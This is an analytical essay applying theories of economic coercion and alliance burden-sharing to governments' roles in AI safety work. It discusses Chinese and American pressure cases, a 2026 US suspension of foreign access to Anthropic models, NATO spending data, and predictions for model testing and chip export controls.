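A government may refuse an AI role it has no objection to because it expects China to punish it for accepting, or accept a role it dislikes because it expects the United States to punish a refusal. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) defines economic coercion as a threat or act by one or more states to disrupt economic exchange with another state unless the target meets a stated political demand. Tariffs, boycotts, frozen assets and suspended aid can all count if they are tied to such a demand. By this definition, the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models was economic coercion only if it came with a demand.

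### How dependence becomes leverage

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade can give one country leverage over another, drawing on Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. Both countries gain from trade, and either can threaten to stop it. The one that would lose less, or could replace the other sooner, has the leverage. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2 per cent of Germany's was with Bulgaria. Hirschman added that exporters who depend on a foreign market will press their own government to stay on good terms with that country, so the stronger country may not need to make threats.

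Total trade is a poor guide when a single product has no substitute. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most money, data or goods pass. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect, if its domestic institutions let it give the hub such orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed. In internet communications, the United States could collect information by itself but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

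Washington has shown that it can cut other countries off from frontier models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive to Anthropic as the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind. Washington might also obtain information through these models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customers' Fable data so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. There is no public sign that American agencies have used such records to watch foreign governments, but a ministry that relied on the model would have to consider the possibility.

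Pressure on a hub reaches companies directly, even if their governments object. After President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, the reinstated US sanctions applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", as Farrell and Newman recount. The French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project that August.

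### Why allies may yield more

Drezner begins with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war gross national product, but Iraq did not give up any Kuwaiti territory until a coalition drove it out by force. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlements in the occupied territories. This cost Israel much less, and there was no military threat, but in August 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to freeze settlement construction.

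Drezner argues that a target expecting many more disputes with the country threatening it worries that yielding now will weaken it next time and invite further threats. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it pays more attention to the immediate cost. States are therefore more eager to coerce adversaries, even though they get more from coercing allies. When the target stands to lose far more than the sender, Drezner predicts significant concessions from an ally and moderate ones from an adversary. When the gap is small, he expects an adversary to concede little and no state to try coercing an ally.

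Drezner (1998) tested these predictions statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and reported strong support. Drezner (2003) adds in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end at the threat, since a target that intends to give in has no reason to suffer the sanctions first. Data on sanctions over economic and regulatory disputes supported this. The cases reported in newspapers are therefore disproportionately those in which the target held out, so a list of them will make coercion look less effective than it is.

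On this theory, Japan and Australia should resist Chinese pressure more than American pressure, because they expect continuing trouble with China. But an alliance is only a rough sign of whether two countries expect to quarrel. If the United States threatens its allies often enough, they will come to expect more threats and should start to yield less.

### Weighing the two punishments

A simple rule combines these pressures. A partner accepts a role if

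B + S − C − qL > −rM

The left side is the partner's expected value from accepting, and the right side is its expected value from refusing. B is the partner's own gain in safety, S is any side benefit, such as better access to chips, and C is the direct cost of doing the work. The partner faces a probability q of punishment with loss L if it accepts, and a probability r of punishment with loss M if it refuses.

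In an invented example, B is 1, S is 3 and C is 1. The partner sees a 30 per cent chance of losing 20 to Chinese retaliation if it accepts, and a 50 per cent chance of losing 4 to American retaliation if it refuses. Accepting is worth 1 + 3 − 1 − (0.3 × 20) = −3 and refusing is worth −(0.5 × 4) = −2, so the partner refuses, although it would gain 3 from the role if nobody retaliated.

If other countries credibly promise to cover half the loss from Chinese retaliation, L falls to 10, accepting is worth 3 − (0.3 × 10) = 0, and the partner accepts. Those countries would have to pay 10 if China retaliated, which gives the promise an expected cost of 3. A smaller promise would also work, since the partner accepts if more than a sixth of the original L is covered.

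Washington could also get the partner to accept by raising M from 4 to 8, which would lower the value of refusing from −2 to −4. The partner would then accept at −3, but it would be worse off than when it could refuse at −2, and it would have good reason to do the work badly or look for a way out. A partner that signs under threat may therefore behave very differently afterwards from one that signs for compensation.

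The rule leaves out Drezner's point about reputation. A government that refuses a role because of a Chinese threat, or accepts one because of an American threat, shows the country that made the threat that threats work. The rule also assumes that a partner that complies escapes American punishment. If Washington might impose tariffs on it anyway, only the difference in risk between accepting and refusing should count, and M matters less.

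### What China has punished

The following five cases are the best documented, with the losses as governments, companies or research institutes measured or estimated them at the time.

| Target | What Beijing objected to | Measured or estimated loss | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016–17 | Hosting an American missile-defence battery | Chinese visitors fell from 8.1 million to 4.2 million; estimated loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP | Kept the battery, gave three assurances |
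| Australia, from 2020 | Calling for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, among other grievances | Exports of the targeted goods to China fell by A$5.4 billion in a year | Kept its policies |
| Lithuania, from 2021 | Letting Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" | Exports to China fell by 80 per cent in January–October 2022 | Kept the office and its name at the time |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Taking control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia | Honda alone expected to lose about 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) in profit | Suspended its order after seven weeks |
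| Japan, 2025–26 | The prime minister's remark about defending Taiwan | Chinese visitors in December 2025 were 45 per cent below the year before | Did not retract the remark |

South Korea's loss shows how unevenly the losses from coercion can fall. The Hyundai Research Institute, which made the estimate, put China's own loss at about 0.01 per cent of its GDP. Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets owned by Lotte, which had given up a golf course for the battery, and Lotte eventually left the Chinese supermarket business. The battery stayed, but in October 2017 Beijing gained a statement from Seoul that South Korea had no plans to add batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. Washington offered no compensation, and in April 2017 Trump said that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the battery.

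Australia lost far less than its exporters had feared, because many found other customers. The Australian treasury calculated that sales of the restricted goods to other countries rose by A$4.4 billion, leaving a shortfall of about A$1 billion in an economy of some A$2 trillion. Winemakers fared worse, because China had been their best market and buyers elsewhere did not make up for the lost sales. China never restricted iron ore, which its steelmakers needed. It removed the main tariffs in 2023 and 2024, after Australia had changed government but kept the alliance and its plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines.

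Only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports went directly to China, so the 80 per cent fall in that trade did limited damage. Beijing then pressed multinational companies, including the German car-parts maker Continental, to stop using Lithuanian components. That gave German industry a reason to complain to Vilnius. Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme, the closest any of these cases comes to the compensation in the rule. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, nonetheless said in January 2022 that the choice of name had been a mistake.

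The Dutch government yielded fastest. On 30 September 2025 it used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of European know-how and production. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe. The chips are cheap and simple, but cars need hundreds of them, and manufacturers soon ran short. The government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun allowing shipments. A Dutch court's separate suspension of the chief executive remained in force.

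Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. If he was right, the two governments simply had similar concerns. But the Netherlands and the car industry suffered the consequences of the dispute.

Japan behaved as Drezner would predict for a country that expects more conflict. Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using force to help another country. China advised its citizens not to visit Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and, in January 2026, banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces and defence industry. Takaichi's party won a large majority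 the next month. Chinese pressure may have helped her, though voters had other reasons to support her.

### Rare earths

China's mineral controls are the form of pressure most relevant to AI hardware, because chips, chipmaking machines and data centres all need small quantities of materials that China refines. China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

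In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements. Within weeks Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week and Suzuki had stopped making one of its cars in Japan because they could not get magnets or parts. In October Beijing announced much broader controls. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. Chinese officials would have reviewed case by case exports meant for advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. These controls closely resembled the American rules on goods made abroad with American technology.

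The October controls have barely operated. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended six of that month's measures, and in return the United States reportedly delayed its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November Beijing extended the suspension, which was due to end in November 2026, but only to 10 January 2027.

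A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, a VOA report republished by Alaska Native News. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements remained, as did the ban on exports for American military use. Chinese officials can therefore still delay a shipment without announcing a new measure.

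Washington and Beijing negotiated these extensions, and other governments had little say in them. In late November it was still unclear whether Japan would get similar relief, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. A partner that restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to help the United States could therefore face a Chinese mineral embargo after the United States had negotiated an exemption for itself.

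### Pressure from Washington

American pressure has often worked on allies, as Drezner's theory predicts. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large digital companies. Ottawa dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due, giving up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years. Japan and South Korea, threatened with tariffs of about 25 per cent that year, accepted 15 per cent and promised to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not authorise those tariffs, but he had other laws he could use.

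Canada gained little by yielding, since Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent five weeks later. Alaska Native News reports that Washington announced plans on 25 November 2026 for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, ten days after its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. If cooperating on AI supply chains does not spare a partner from tariffs, the threat of tariffs gives it less reason to cooperate.

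The threats over Greenland went furthest. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, to start at 10 per cent in February and rise to 25 per cent in June unless Denmark agreed to sell the island. He withdrew the threat four days later, citing the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general, though Denmark had conceded no territory. Drezner lists non-negotiable demands as a caveat to his model, and a demand for part of an ally's territory is an especially clear example.

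Anger over Greenland does not seem to have kept European governments out of American technology schemes. Of the eight threatened countries, Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden appear in The National's list of Pax Silica members that June, while Denmark and France do not. These governments may have separated the two matters, or decided they could not risk another quarrel with Washington.

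They also kept signing while the most advanced American models were out of reach. The order to Anthropic arrived on 12 June without details of the security concern. Anthropic said that the government had in mind a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but that the company had seen this method used to find only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had let British and American government testers examine those safeguards before the launch, so Britain's part in the testing had not protected its access.

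According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Washington first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the remaining controls about a week later, on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. On 25 June, during the block, 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI opportunity.

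The order was not economic coercion by Drezner's definition, because it demanded nothing of any foreign government. The Trump administration cited the risk that hostile users would get past the safeguards, and a government may reasonably stop the export of a dangerous product while it checks the risk. Partners still learned from the order how large M could be, and that they might suffer the loss even if they refused nothing. The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which carries an Axios report.

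Some governments immediately began to reduce their dependence. Kim's *앤트로픽 ‘미토스’ 사용제한, 美 동맹들에 AI 경각심 불러* reports that French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced his government would adopt models based on Mistral's technology, since France could not rely only on the goodwill of certain partners. The French domestic intelligence agency chose a French supplier to replace the American company Palantir. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

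The researchers quoted there disagreed about what Europe should do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European project on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build models to compete with Mythos. He preferred contracts that guaranteed access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. His approach would be quicker, but it would depend mainly on the trade threats, because a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the company was obeying a government order.

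In South Korea, The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) argued for domestic models, several foreign suppliers and an indispensable position in the supply chain. It pointed to the Netherlands, which has a seat at every major negotiation on export controls because of ASML. Being indispensable gives a country bargaining power, but it also attracts demands. The MATCH Act, for example, is in Congress because the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that China cannot replace.

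### Which cases concern AI roles

Most of this record offers only analogies. The disputes over missile defence, Covid-19, Taiwan's diplomatic status, digital taxes and Greenland show what each power is willing to do to a partner and how partners respond, but not what Beijing would do to a government that tested models or relayed warnings. There is no public case of China punishing a government for joining the Network or signing the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration is only weeks old, and Beijing may also consider it too vague to justify retaliation.

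Chip controls provide the only direct evidence of Chinese retaliation, and it is mixed. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its export rules for lithography machines, Beijing announced licensing for gallium and germanium exports. The measure applied to every country, not just the Netherlands. In September 2024 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota had told the Japanese government it feared losing access to critical minerals. More than two years later, Japan still let its companies service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Tokyo also had commercial reasons for this, but the episode looks like the kind of coercion Drezner describes, which succeeds at the threat stage.

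China took its harshest measures against the Netherlands and Japan over Nexperia and Taiwan, and did nothing comparable in response to either country's 2023 export rules. A government might conclude that q and L are fairly small for a narrow licensing rule that does not name China. It might also conclude that Chinese threats have kept the rules narrow.

The direct American cases involve access and jurisdiction, and the MATCH Act is the clearest. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies, which could make a partner hesitate to write testing duties into law. The White House also asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, which directly affected Britain's role but did not punish it for refusing anything.

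Another test may be under way. BOL News reports that new American restrictions on AI technology in November 2026 led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to suspend some shipments to Chinese customers. China's foreign ministry had warned of possible countermeasures. If China takes them against Seoul rather than Washington, other partners will learn that an AI-related role can bring retaliation even when a foreign law imposed the role.

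### Remedies

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is the only remedy here with detailed legal powers. It covers threats and acts by a country that interferes with the choices of the EU or one of its members. The Commission has up to four months to investigate, and member governments then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide by weighted majority whether coercion has taken place. If talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs or restrict the other country's access to European services markets, public contracts and investment. No single member can veto the finding, so China or the United States would have to win over a group of governments to block it.

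The instrument is slow compared with recent disputes. Trump gave the Europeans 15 days' notice of his Greenland tariffs, and the Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order after seven weeks. President Macron called for using the instrument in January, but Trump withdrew his threat before the EU had begun the procedure. Share prices had also fallen and some Republican senators had objected, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of European retaliation contributed to his decision. The instrument mainly reduces q, by making a would-be coercer expect losses of its own. It does not set up a fund to pay a company like Lotte, and it protects only EU members.

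Victor Cha of Georgetown University proposed a broader arrangement in *Collective Resilience* (2023), in which countries that China has coerced would promise to retaliate together if it coerced any of them again. Cha calculated that these countries sell China about $47 billion a year of goods for which they supply more than 70 per cent of its imports. One country alone could do little by withholding its share, but a group could threaten to cut off products that Chinese industry would struggle to replace. He intends the promise to deter China, so that members would rarely have to act on it.

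Beijing would have to believe the coalition's promise to retaliate together. Japan, for example, would need to stop profitable exports to China because China had punished Lithuania, and accept the risk of being punished next. When China shut out Australian barley in 2020, Canadian and French farmers sold it more of theirs. Drezner's theory suggests that a standing coalition would also make China expect more conflict, and so make it more willing to bear losses than back down. Cha designed the scheme against China, but many of the same countries would need something similar against tariffs from the United States, the strongest member of the proposed coalition.

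Stockpiles reduce L rather than q, and a government can build them without anyone else's agreement. After China held up rare-earth shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan built reserves and helped finance the Australian producer Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports has since fallen from about 90 per cent to about 60. Even a determined effort is slow, and Japan still depends almost entirely on China for some of the heavier elements. Nobody can stockpile access to a closed AI model, because the developer keeps the weights. A ministry could keep a copy of an open-weight model as a reserve, but it would be less capable than the newest closed models and would soon be out of date.

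The San Francisco Declaration deals with coercion in a single clause of its preamble. According to the text in Tulsa Today, the signatories stress "the importance of coordinated efforts to address economic coercion", along with supply-chain disruptions and distorted markets. They do not say who decides that coercion has happened, who would retaliate or who would pay. They also do not name a coercer, so on its face the clause would cover American tariffs as well as Chinese export bans. Washington evidently has its rivals in mind. Jacob Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that "our opponents" were using AI supply chains for political coercion and that dependency was "being used as a leash".

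His complaint about China is well founded, and diversified suppliers would reduce Beijing's leverage over his partners. But in the invented example the partner refuses because nobody has promised to share its losses, and the clause does not change that. The Declaration's proposed working group on supply-chain cooperation could draft such a promise, with a sum of money and a rule for paying it out. In July the Emirati official Omran Sharaf raised a different concern, telling Axios, in the report carried by Ya Libnan, that trusted partners should help set controls on frontier technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

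## What does the economic theory of alliances predict?

A government may also turn down a role because it expects another government to do the work anyway. The decision rule for coercion treated the partner's own gain in safety, B, as fixed, but B depends on what everyone else does. If American testers will examine a model thoroughly regardless, Canada gains little extra safety by examining it too. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in military alliances, where no authority can make a member pay.

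### Olson and Zeckhauser's model

A public good is a benefit that its suppliers can't keep anyone from enjoying, and that one user's enjoyment doesn't reduce for others. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats NATO's defence as a public good. If NATO's forces deterred the Soviet Union from attacking West Germany and France, they also protected Belgium at almost no extra cost. Belgium could then free ride, enjoying the protection while leaving others to pay for it.

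In this model, each government buys defence until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to itself, ignoring the benefit to its allies. The alliance therefore ends up with less defence than its members would jointly be willing to pay for. The largest member, meaning the one that places the highest total value on defence, also bears a larger share of the costs than of the benefits. A big economy usually raises the value a country places on defence, and a border with the enemy can too.

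Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that American lectures about fair shares of the cost would do no good, because small members were pursuing their own interests, as the United States was. Small members also tend to have the advantage in bargaining, because a large ally can hardly threaten to leave them undefended when the enemy would gain from it.

The theory has two exceptions. In an all-out war, a government might not cut its own effort when its allies do more. Britain, for example, did not cut its effort as American forces built up between 1941 and 1944. Members can also agree to split the cost of each additional unit of defense in proportion to what it is worth to them.

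### A worked example

Suppose each country gains v ln G from a total level of safety G, where ln is the natural logarithm, and pays 1 for each unit it supplies. One more unit is then worth v/G, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Let v be 100 for the large state and 20 for the small one.

Alone, the large state would buy 100 units, the point at which another unit is worth just what it costs (100/100 = 1). The small state would buy 20. If the two cooperate and pool their contributions, the large state still supplies 100 units and the small state supplies none, because another unit is worth only 20/100 = 0.2 to it. But another unit would be worth about 1.2 to the two together, and they would do best at 120 units, where (100 + 20)/120 = 1.

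In this version, free riding is mainly a dispute about who pays. The large state pays the whole cost but gets only five-sixths of the benefit of each unit. The undersupply matters less, because going from 100 units to 120 would add about 21.9 in joint benefits at a cost of 20, a net gain of only 1.9.

Splitting the cost of additional units would solve the problem. If the large state pays five-sixths of the cost of each extra unit and the small state pays one-sixth, both want 120 units. The small state pays 3.3 for the last 20 units and gains 3.6 from them, while the large state pays 16.7 and gains 18.2.

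The small state supplies nothing only because the example leaves out income. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a small ally whose wealth affects its demand for defence will normally contribute something, but less than its proportional share.

### When contributions do not add up

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that contributions to a public good may combine in other ways. On an island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall along its own land, the lowest stretch determines whether everybody floods. He called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, the city is safe as long as the best of them hits.

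The same two states behave very differently in the three cases.

| How contributions combine | What each state supplies | Resulting level | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | Large 100, small 0 | 100 | 120 in total |
| The smallest counts | 20 each | 20 | 60 each |
| The largest counts | Large 100, small 0 | 100 | 120 from one state |

When the smallest contribution sets the level, the large state would like a level of 100, but anything it supplies beyond 20 is wasted because the small state stops there. Twenty is the best they can do without a payment, and they could also get stuck lower, since neither gains by raising its contribution alone. Raising the level by one unit now costs 2, because each state must supply one more unit, so the joint optimum is where 120/G = 2, which gives G = 60.

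Without a subsidy, the small state would lose by raising its contribution from 20 to 60. It would pay 40 more and gain 20 ln 3, or about 22, for a net loss of about 18. The large state would also pay 40 more but would gain about 110, so it could cover the small state's loss, or considerably more, and still come out ahead. With a weakest-link good, the large state therefore gains by subsidising the small one. If it doesn't, the two together give up about 52, compared with 1.9 when contributions add up.

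When only the largest contribution counts, the large state supplies 100 and the small state supplies nothing. A small state that spent 20 on a separate effort would add no safety. It could help only by putting money or people into the large state's effort.

Real cases often fall in between. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call these intermediate goods "weaker-link" and "better-shot", and their examples include atmospheric monitoring and computer viruses. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Allies' contributions to defence may not simply add up either. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a statistical test to distinguish best-shot from weakest-link alliances and applied it to four alliances, including the Warsaw Pact.

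### Private benefits and clubs

Military spending also gives a country benefits that its allies do not share, such as jobs, prestige, or soldiers to deal with floods and rebellions. Todd Sandler and several co-authors added these benefits to the theory with the joint product model, which *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) presents alongside the original model. The larger the unshared part of the benefit, the more a small state will spend on its own military.

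In the example where contributions add up, suppose that each of the first ten units the small state supplies also brings it a private benefit of 0.9. Each unit is then worth at least 1.1 to the small state and costs it 1, so it supplies all ten. The large state, which wants a total of 100, cuts its own supply to 90. The burden is now more equal, but nobody is safer because the total hasn't changed. An ally that starts contributing may therefore only be replacing what the leader would have supplied. The total would rise if the large state had private reasons to keep supplying 100.

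Private benefits also mean that quarrels among allies can be useful. Olson and Zeckhauser remarked that allies may keep larger forces because they distrust one another, and that the United States should perhaps not hope for too much unity.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, small states can free ride because nobody can exclude them. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) deals with goods, such as a swimming pool, that members share but can close to people who don't pay. If the large state in the example could keep its 100 units from the small one, the small state would have only its own 20. To avoid that, it would pay up to about 52 instead of nothing. That is the 20 it would save plus 20 ln 5, or about 32, for the higher level of safety.

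The threat to exclude has to be believable, and it is believable when the leader loses nothing by carrying it out, which is seldom the case in defence. Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, examined 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free rode 45 per cent of the time, and their choice depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. These governments were fighting insurgencies with American troops on their soil, so their situation was very different from that of a ministry deciding whether to fund a testing institute. But the study covers specific requests, which resemble AI roles more than total defence budgets do.

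### What NATO's Cold War budgets show

To test their model, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members (all but Iceland) by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of output each spent on defence. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with the United States at 9 per cent and Luxembourg at 1.7 per cent. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For 1964 it was 0.49, which was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and for 1960 it was 0.635.

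Portugal was an outlier, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest spending share, 7.7 per cent, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Dropping Portugal from the table raises the correlation to about 0.73.

Their more persuasive evidence came from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so under the theory, small states had no special reason to hold back. Smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on this infrastructure (the correlation between income and share was −0.538). The same governments thus behaved differently under a different payment rule. The rule may not be the only cause, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which therefore had their own reasons to pay.

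The link between size and spending then weakened. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) reports that Sandler and John Forbes found a correlation of 0.319 for 1960 and only 0.099 for 1975. The 1960 figure is half of Olson and Zeckhauser's, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the data or the exact measure. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to NATO's 1967 adoption of "flexible response", which relied less on the threat of all-out nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence covers every ally at once, but tanks and air defences mostly protect the country they are in, so a small ally had to buy its own.

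Plümper and Neumayer made the more basic objection that a correlation between a country's size and its defence spending can't show that Denmark was free riding. The United States had troops and interests all over the world, and would have spent a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark did even if NATO had never existed.

They looked at changes in military spending instead. For twelve allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much a country's spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American spending. If an ally fully matched either one, its two responses would add up to 1. They called a total below 1 free riding.

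Eleven of the twelve allies scored below 1. The exception was again Portugal, although West Germany's result depended on how the test was specified. This supports the theory, but the degree of free riding had no relation to the size of the economy (a correlation of 0.10, easily due to chance). Britain, one of the biggest allies, had the lowest total, −0.36, while West Germany had 0.63 and Norway 0.51. Geography explained more. With Portugal left out, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free rode less (a correlation of −0.72). Turkey didn't fit this pattern, since it bordered the Soviet Union but scored −0.19.

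They acknowledge that their method measures growth, so a country that always spent little but kept pace with the Americans would not count as a free rider. Britain's score may also partly reflect its withdrawal from its empire, which reduced the forces it needed for reasons unrelated to NATO. And with only eleven or twelve countries, a single one can change the correlation a lot. However, PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* reports that a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, not just NATO, also challenges the claim that small members free ride.

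In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Alexander Lanoszka disputes the term "free riding". He argues that European allies agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a Cold War bargain with the United States. If he is right, their restraint was a contribution that defence budgets don't record. A country that gives up sales of chipmaking equipment makes a similar contribution, which a count of AI safety spending would not include.

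### Spending since the Hague pledge

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members pledged to spend at least 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035, and up to 1.5 per cent more on related needs such as protecting networks. They must submit annual plans and will review the balance of spending in 2029, according to NATO (2026). Spain obtained an exemption.

The ranking in NATO's estimates for 2026 differs greatly from that of 1964. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from a research centre in Estonia, puts Lithuania first at 5.33 per cent of GDP, followed by Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92, Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65. The United States is above 3 per cent. 444's *A NATO-főtitkár szerint egy nemzedék óta nem volt ilyen veszélyes a biztonsági* (2026) reports that Britain has so far funded a rise to only 2.7 per cent.

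Three of the alliance's smaller economies therefore spend the largest shares, the opposite of what their size would predict. They also border Russia, which is consistent with Plümper and Neumayer's findings. Greece gets a private benefit from its spending, since it has long armed itself partly against Turkey, a fellow member.

The American share of the total has fallen less than these rankings might suggest. By the figures in Olson and Zeckhauser's table, the United States had 60 per cent of the members' combined output in 1964 and about 71 per cent of their defence spending. In 2025 it had 52 per cent of the output and 60 per cent of the spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). It still pays more than its share of output would imply, by roughly the same margin, though much of the money goes to forces for other parts of the world.

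The other members are catching up. ICDS reports that Europe and Canada accounted for 30.3 per cent of NATO's spending in 2021 and should reach 42.7 per cent in 2026. The pledge can't explain most of this increase. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) estimates that European and Canadian spending rose by 54 per cent in real terms between 2022 and 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Members had promised in 2014 to aim for 2 per cent of GDP, but only seven had reached it by 2022.

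Each version of the theory can explain the increase. Russia's invasion raised the value that Europeans place on defence. According to 444, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in September that Europe had long assumed the United States would provide most of the military power and pay the bill, and that Trump's return had changed this. In the model, an ally that expects less from the large state will buy more defence itself. Trump's threats also make NATO more like a club. These changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the budgets which mattered most.

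*Brothers in Arms* (2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which players allied against an outside enemy free rode far less than the standard theory predicts, but this solidarity could quickly disappear once the enemy was gone. The players risked small sums, so their behavior is only a rough guide to how finance ministries would act. Still, burden sharing may be easiest in an alliance against a visible opponent, and partners in AI safety don't all have the same opponent in mind.

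The cost-sharing exception still applies to NATO's common funds. CSIS reports that the United States pays about 14.9 per cent of them under a formula based on national income, compared with 60 per cent of the alliance's total defence spending. The common funds came to only about €4.6 billion in 2025, and governments accept a formula more readily for small sums.

### Predictions for the three kinds of work

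Testing a frontier model before release is mostly a best-shot good. If one institute finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, everyone is safer, and a second institute that finds the same flaw adds little. Testing also resembles a club good, because findings and access to the model can be withheld. The theory therefore predicts that one or two institutes will do most of the pre-release testing of any model, and that other partners will add staff or money mainly where this gets them access or findings they would otherwise lack. If several partners each paid for a full test of the same model even though they expected to get the results without paying, that would count against the theory.

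This prediction assumes that different testers find mostly the same flaws. If a Japanese team finds flaws that an American team misses, their contributions add up and duplication is useful. The prediction also assumes that partners trust the leading tester. A government that doubts the American results has its own reason to run tests, and will do more testing than the theory predicts. Finally, the prediction assumes that whoever controls access is willing to admit those who contribute. If contributors are turned away, the prospect of access gives governments no reason to contribute.

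Export control comes closer to a weakest-link good. If three countries can supply a machine and two of them refuse, China buys from the third. Finished chips move through whichever port has the weakest checks. The theory predicts that controls on an item will be about as tight as those of the most permissive country able to supply it. It also predicts that this country will tighten its controls only if the United States, which wants them most, compensates or threatens it. In the worked example, the compensation needed was at least 18. If a supplier kept its controls much tighter than its competitors' without payment or pressure, that would be evidence against the prediction.

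The main assumption here is that the suppliers can replace one another. That isn't true of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for which the Dutch decision alone sets the level of control. The permissive supplier must also have enough capacity. A supplier that can ship only a few machines a year weakens the control without destroying it, which makes the control a weaker-link good. Partners must also gain something from the control themselves. In the example, a small state with v = 0 would contribute nothing without a subsidy, and a government that sees chip controls as a way of protecting American companies' lead may be close to that position.

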